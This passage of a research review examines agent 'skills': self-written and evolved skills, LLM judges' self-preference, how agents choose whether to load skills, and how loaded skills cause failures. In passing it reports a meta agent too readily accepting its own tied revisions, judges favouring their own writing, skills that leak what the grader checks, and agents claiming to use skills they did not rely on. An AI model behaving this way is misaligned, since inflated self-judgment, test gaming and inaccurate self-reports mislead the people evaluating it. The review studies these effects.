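| Skills given to GPT-6 Luna | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without feedback | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
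| Revised over two rounds by SkillEvolver, an earlier system | 54.5% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with the meta agent's original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

The skills that the model wrote without feedback lowered scores by 2.6 points, while those it wrote with feedback raised them by 15.2 points. A lack of evidence about what goes wrong therefore probably explains much of the weakness of self-written skills in the other studies. The 2.6-point loss is much closer to the February result from *SkillsBench* than to its current one.

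Skill∞'s lead over human-curated skills calls for more caution, because five mathematics tasks account for about 3.1 of the 4.3 points. The pass rate on those tasks was 92% with Skill∞ and 40% with the curated skills. On the other 78 tasks, the lead was a little over one point, and the curated skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance. But Skill∞ led by 5.3 points with a different model and by 3.6 points in a different harness, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

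The curated skills also did not go through a comparable round of trial and revision against these tests. In one published example, the task was to export the parts of a 3D scene, and every trial with the starting skill failed. The meta agent read the program that generates the correct answers and saw how it assigns each part to a group. It added that rule to the skill, with a script to apply it, and all five test trials passed. The rule is general enough to help with similar scenes, but a skill based on a reference solution can only help this much when the test tasks follow the same conventions as the training tasks.

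Skill∞ also provides some direct evidence about how a model judges instructions it wrote. While improving a skill for the 3D task, the meta agent accepted two new versions in a row, even though the same error kept appearing in the tests and the second version only tied with the first. The meta agent's instructions allowed it to accept a tie if the change addressed a problem it had diagnosed, and it accepted 83% of tied versions. Tao and colleagues' system then rewrote the instructions to require evidence from the run of progress on that problem, and the rate fell to 54%. Accepting a tie isn't necessarily a mistake, and the older version was often the model's own work too, but the model apparently was quick to treat its latest change as successful.

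### Which remedy fixes which loop

Using a judge from another model family probably addresses only a small part of the first loop. If about 90% of measured self-preference is ordinary error, a different judge of the same ability will make many of the same wrong choices. A more capable judge would help more than an equally capable one from another family.

Different companies' models are also not fully independent. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on text that the judges generated. When they replaced single judges with a majority vote of judges from five model families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The check in which other companies' models re-graded the answers from chosen prompts was more reassuring, since the same system stayed ahead with every grader.

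Hiding the author's name does little by itself to reduce self-preference, because judges favor their own writing even when they aren't told who wrote what. Rewriting the candidates in one style helps more, and so does starting the judge in a clean context, without the reasoning that led to a draft. Neither helps when the draft contains an error that the judge would also make.

Of these remedies, only a score from outside the loop addresses the second loop, and it also exposes errors from the first. It fails when the instructions reveal what the grader checks, as the list of risk labels and the web-page skill did.

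## What agents do when they decide for themselves whether to load instructions

With staged loading, an agent has a list of skill descriptions and decides which skills to open as it works. Its choices are implicit judgements about which skills will help. Unlike a rating test, they show how an agent chooses when it must also attend to the task.

A record of these choices doesn't show why the agent made them. An agent that opened no skill may have decided it could manage alone, or it may never have considered the list. An agent that opened one may only have been checking whether it was useful, since the description gives so little detail, and the skill may then have had no effect on its work. To learn whether an agent loads skills when it needs them, researchers also have to run the same tasks without skills.

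### Loading rates and need

Su, Long and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, using 5,400 problems from six benchmarks that covered mathematics, logic, medical calculation, programming and questions that require tools. They prepared 636 skills that fit the problems and mixed them with 25,626 skills from the web. For each problem, a keyword search returned 50 candidate skills, and the agent could open any of them or none.

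Su and colleagues then split each model's problems by whether it had solved them without skills. They kept only the 4,520 problems for which the search had found a fitting skill, so the agent always had a suitable one to open. The table shows how often each model opened at least one skill:

| Model | Problems it solved alone | Problems it failed alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.6% | 20.8% | −2.8 |
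| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 69.4% | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 28.0% | 32.1% | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 21.0% | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.7% | 10.1% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.5% | 56.0% | −3.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.0% | 41.5% | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 40.2% | +5.8 |
| All runs together | 36.9% | 36.9% | +0.1 |

Overall, the agents loaded skills at the same rate whether or not they could already solve the problem, and six of the eight models loaded them less often on the problems they had failed. The agents opened skills for more than a third of the problems they could already solve and opened none for 63% of the problems they couldn't. A skill can't improve an answer that is already right, so a model that judged need well would load skills far more often on the problems it had failed.

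A single failure is an imperfect sign that the agent needed a skill. Answers vary from run to run, so some problems land in the wrong group by chance, and no skill could have prevented some of the failures. Both effects would shrink a real difference, but they probably wouldn't hide a large one. Combining six benchmarks could also hide better judgement within each.

Differences between the benchmarks don't suggest good judgement either. Qwen3-235B opened a skill on 77% of the problems about applying theorems, where the right skill raised its score by 4.3 points, but on only 1.5% of the questions that require tools, where the right skill raised its score by 15.9 points.

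The strongest models did respond to relevance. GPT-5.4 opened a skill 36.6% of the time when the search had found a fitting one and 3.6% of the time when it hadn't. For GLM-5.1 the rates were 43.5% and 8.2%. Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of this gap, but the gap is much larger than either model's response to need.

Su and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the skill. These are the average scores of the six open-weight models they tested:

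| What the model had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 44.0% |
| The top search result, every time | 48.3% |
| Any of the 50 candidates it chose to open while working | 48.3% |
| One of the 50 candidates, which it had to pick before starting | 55.2% |
| The right skill | 61.4% |

Models that had to pick a skill first did 6.9 points better than models that could choose freely. Forced choice had an advantage here because every problem had a skill written for its type. It would be less attractive in ordinary work, where many tasks need no skill. Still, the result suggests that agents choose badly when they have to choose and work at the same time.

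### Choosing while working, and choosing as the only job

In October 2026, Liu, Chen and Zhang tested that possibility in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, each with one or more skills written for it, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the library. They measured the share of the task's own skills that the agent opened. In a separate condition, the same model saw the same task and library but only had to choose skills.

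| Model | Opened while working, no irrelevant skills | Opened while working, 1,000 irrelevant skills | Chosen as its only job, 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 79.6% | 20.9% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.8% | 40.5% | 80.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62.3% | 21.5% | 58.4% |

The models could still recognise most of the right skills among 1,000 others, but they often didn't open them while working. The share of runs in which the agent opened nothing rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Agents rarely opened the wrong skills instead; only about 7% of runs at the largest scale included a skill from outside the task's own set.

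The content of the irrelevant skills' descriptions explains this better than the length of the list does, perhaps because each description reads like another instruction to keep in mind. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of the right skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, compared with 73.5% when there were no irrelevant skills. Hiding only the descriptions raised the share almost as much, though that test had a single run per task and model.

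Telling agents to consider skills before starting a task helped less than making the choice of skills a separate job. With that reminder, agents named 39.9% of the right skills in their first reply, compared with 70.6% when choosing was their only job. Agents also sometimes didn't load the skills they had planned to load. On a task about adaptive cruise control, GLM-5 listed three skills it would load, opened only one, and failed the task.

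These results are a good argument for giving the choice to a separate instance, which need not be a stronger model. When the library included 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents that chose for themselves solved 38.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 51.6% when a separate instance first chose up to five skills and the working agent saw only those. The separate step also cut the average run from about 1.97 million tokens to 547,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the shorter list rather than from better choices. With only ten irrelevant skills, the separate step didn't help, as agents solved 52.4% of the tasks with it and 54.3% without it.

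The separate instance can leave out something the agent later needs. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, it gave the agent an average of 1.78 of the 2.52 right skills per task. The agent then ignored some of the skills it received.

The experiment also tests relevance much more than need. The selector had to find skills that someone had already matched to the task, and nobody checked whether the model could have done the task without them. A separate instance might judge need less well than the working agent, because it hasn't run into any difficulties with the task.

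In a smaller test on 37 tasks, the share of the right skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% as the library grew, but it solved only one task fewer. It may have used good judgement and skipped mainly the skills it could do without, or it may have overlooked them and been lucky. Only running those tasks without skills could help show which.

### Larger libraries and the coverage rating

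*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* followed agents through increasingly realistic conditions in April 2026, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a library of 34,198 public skills. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the pass rates were:

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, free choice | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distractors, free choice | 43.5% |
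| Five skills that the agent found by searching a library that included the curated ones | 40.1% |
| Five skills that the agent found after the curated ones were gone | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

When Claude was free to choose which skills to load, it opened all the curated ones in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distractors were present. Instructing the models to load everything added 4.2 points for Claude and 9.6 for Qwen3.5-397B. It made no clear difference for Kimi K2.5, which had less room to change because it already opened at least one skill in 86% of runs.

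Claude's restraint was sometimes sensible. It opened a skill in 44% of runs when its search could find curated skills, but in only 16% when it couldn't. Without curated skills to find, Qwen still opened a skill in 55% of runs and Kimi in 38%, and both scored slightly lower than they did with no skills. The study's conclusion that poor skills mislead weaker models more is plausible, but losses of 0.8 and 2.0 points over 252 runs could easily be chance.

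The study also reports GPT-5.4's average coverage rating of the retrieved skills, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each model and setting, so readers can compare the ratings with the net gains. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks and no curated skills.

| Setting | Claude: coverage, net gain | Kimi: coverage, net gain | Qwen: coverage, net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the library | 4.01, +4.7 | 3.83, +11.7 | 3.85, +6.2 |
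| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 3.49, +3.0 | 3.31, −2.0 | 3.39, −0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.02, +3.7 | 3.96, +4.0 | 4.08, −0.5 |

On SkillsBench, coverage and net gain fell together for all three models, so the judge could tell when the better skills were missing. Across settings and models, coverage and net gain are only weakly related. The highest-rated sets, at 4.08, came with a small loss, and the correlation over all nine pairs is about 0.42, which isn't distinguishable from zero with so few pairs. The study doesn't compare ratings with results task by task, which someone choosing skills for one task would need.

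The rating also describes skills that the agent may never have read. With the curated skills removed, Claude opened no skills in 84% of runs, so good coverage could not have helped it in those runs.

The study used the ratings to explain when it helps to rewrite skills. In the version that worked best, the agent tried the task with the retrieved skills, assessed its own attempt without seeing the tests, and wrote new skills for a fresh run. This raised the pass rate by an average of 3.3 points in the six cases with high coverage and 1.5 points in the three with low coverage.

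Kimi was an exception. Its coverage was 3.83 with the curated skills in the library, but rewriting lowered its pass rate by 6.8 points while raising the share of runs in which it opened a skill from 70% to 95%. A description that an instance writes for one particular task will look relevant to the next instance, whether or not the instructions behind it are good.

### Separating content, discovery and memory

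SkillBuffBench, a benchmark that Dong and colleagues described in November 2026, is designed to measure the value of skills separately from the difficulty of finding them. The agent attempts each task under three conditions: with no skills, with skills that a person picked for the task, and with a general library from which it picks its own. The difference in performance between the first two conditions measures what the skills can contribute, and the difference between the last two measures what the agent loses by having to find them.

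The hand-picked skills are only made available, so the agent can still ignore them, as Claude often did in the April study. The first gap depends on both how much the skills help and whether the agent opens them. A fourth condition that forced the agent to load the skills would separate the two effects. Dong and colleagues do record which skills the agent saw, loaded and used, so they can at least tell a skill that didn't help from one that the agent never opened.

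They also run every condition with and without memory of earlier successes. Memory can change whether an agent needs a skill. For example, an agent that remembers how it repaired a similar workbook last week may gain nothing from a spreadsheet skill that would have helped it then. A judge that doesn't know what the agent remembers could still recommend the skill.

The planned experiment includes 3,168 runs across 11 models and four harnesses, with three repeats, but only four tasks. The results will therefore be more informative about differences between models and harnesses on those tasks than about how skills perform in general. Dong and colleagues plan to add more tasks.

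### How instructions do harm once loaded

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after a skill is loaded, without letting the agent choose whether to load it. It tested 98 public software skills, each on ten tasks written to exercise what the skill is supposed to teach. Each of four combinations of model and harness did every task once without the skill and once with its full text in the prompt.

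The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Han and colleagues classify four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. Even if no skill had any effect, testing 98 of them at the usual 5% level would flag about five, which is close to the six found here. The two largest effects are more convincing because each had the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points on average, and one about asynchronous Python lowered it by 17.0.

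The clearest example of harm came from a skill with templates for GitHub workflows, the files that tell GitHub which automated jobs to run. The task asked for four such files in a folder called ci. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. One of the skill's templates was almost exactly what the task needed, but its first line named a different folder. With the skill, the model followed the template, put the files in the wrong place and failed 14 checks. The close match may be why the model followed the template's details instead of the user's instructions.

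In 118 pairs of runs, the skill lowered the share of checks passed by at least 50 percentage points. In 39 of those pairs, the checks could not find the agent's required file because it was missing or misplaced.

One run of each kind isn't enough to tell how much of this harm would recur. Guo and colleagues ran 199 tasks with a plausible but wrong skill, and 12 answers went from right to wrong. When they repeated those runs, only six of the 12 were still wrong.

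A skill can also change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, gave 12 models 300 logic puzzles with and without a skill, and tried several altered versions of it. One version kept the skill's name but replaced its procedure with instructions to look for contradictions. With this version, 42 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers went from wrong to right and 46 went from right to wrong. These changes affected 29% of its answers but lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

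A judge that knew which 42 puzzles would benefit from the skill could have turned that loss into a gain of 14 points. A real judge probably could not achieve this, because some results would have changed after almost any edit to the prompt. Each figure comes from one run per condition, so it is unclear how many of the changes the skill's advice caused.

Hu and colleagues had a model judge from the skill and the agent's reasoning whether the skill had affected the answer. The model judged that it had in 76% of runs, and was correct in 31% of those. The skill had changed the answer in about 34% of all runs, so the model did no better than picking runs at random. The agents' own accounts were no more useful, since the agents reported using the skill in 95% of runs.

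### Harms a judge could foresee

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, sorted 125 failures by cause. In each, Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with one skill but passed it with no skill or with a different one. Obviously irrelevant skills were rarely to blame. The three main causes differ in what a judge would have to know to predict them:

| Cause | Failures | What a judge would need |
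|---|---|---|
| The agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out | 86 | Knowledge of the right method, and of how the agent will read the skill |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 | The task and the skill's full text |
| The skill didn't suit the software environment | 13 | The skill's full text and a description of the environment |

The last two causes account for 30% of the failures, and careful reading could plausibly catch many of them. Anyone who compares the GitHub template with the task can see that the template names the wrong folder. An agent that chooses skills from their descriptions can't make that comparison, but a separate judge with the full text could. Cheng and colleagues' method of checking a skill against each step of a task already includes a label for such conflicts.

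The 86 failures in the first row are harder for a judge to catch. A judge can notice a wrong formula in a skill only if it knows the right one. In other cases the skill is sound but the agent misapplies it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes agents that follow plausible guidance mechanically or miss a condition attached to it.

A skill with a visible error can still help one model while hurting another. Hu and colleagues tested another version of the logic skill with an added false rule, which let the model infer "every B is an A" from "every A is a B". GPT-5-mini, which had solved every puzzle without a skill, lost 19 points with the faulty one. GPT-5.4-mini had solved only 29% without a skill, and it gained 50 points with the faulty one, almost as much as with the correct one. A judge that rejected the skill because of its false rule would have prevented GPT-5-mini's loss but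 also GPT-5.4-mini's much larger gain.

Some benefits are just as hard to predict from a skill's text. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a skill about a JavaScript testing tool added 41 points for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and had no consistent effect in the other three combinations of model and harness. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini installed the tool in only four of ten tasks, while the others nearly always installed it. To predict the benefit, a judge would have needed to know that GPT-5.4-mini often doesn't install the tool on its own.

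Wasted time and tokens may be easier to predict than failure. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* also covers 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used far more time or tokens than it did without the skill or with another one. The main cause in 67 of these cases was excessive checking, and an instruction to run the full test suite after a small edit is easy to spot when reading a skill.

None of these studies asked a judge to predict the harm before the run. Dong and colleagues built a tool to identify the cause of a failure, and its results matched their labels in 111 of the 125 cases, but it uses the records of both runs. The tasks in *SWE-Skills-Bench* would be suitable for testing prediction. A judge could read each task alongside its skill and mark any instruction that contradicts the task. Researchers could then check whether the marked pairs include the 39 with missing or misplaced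 files.
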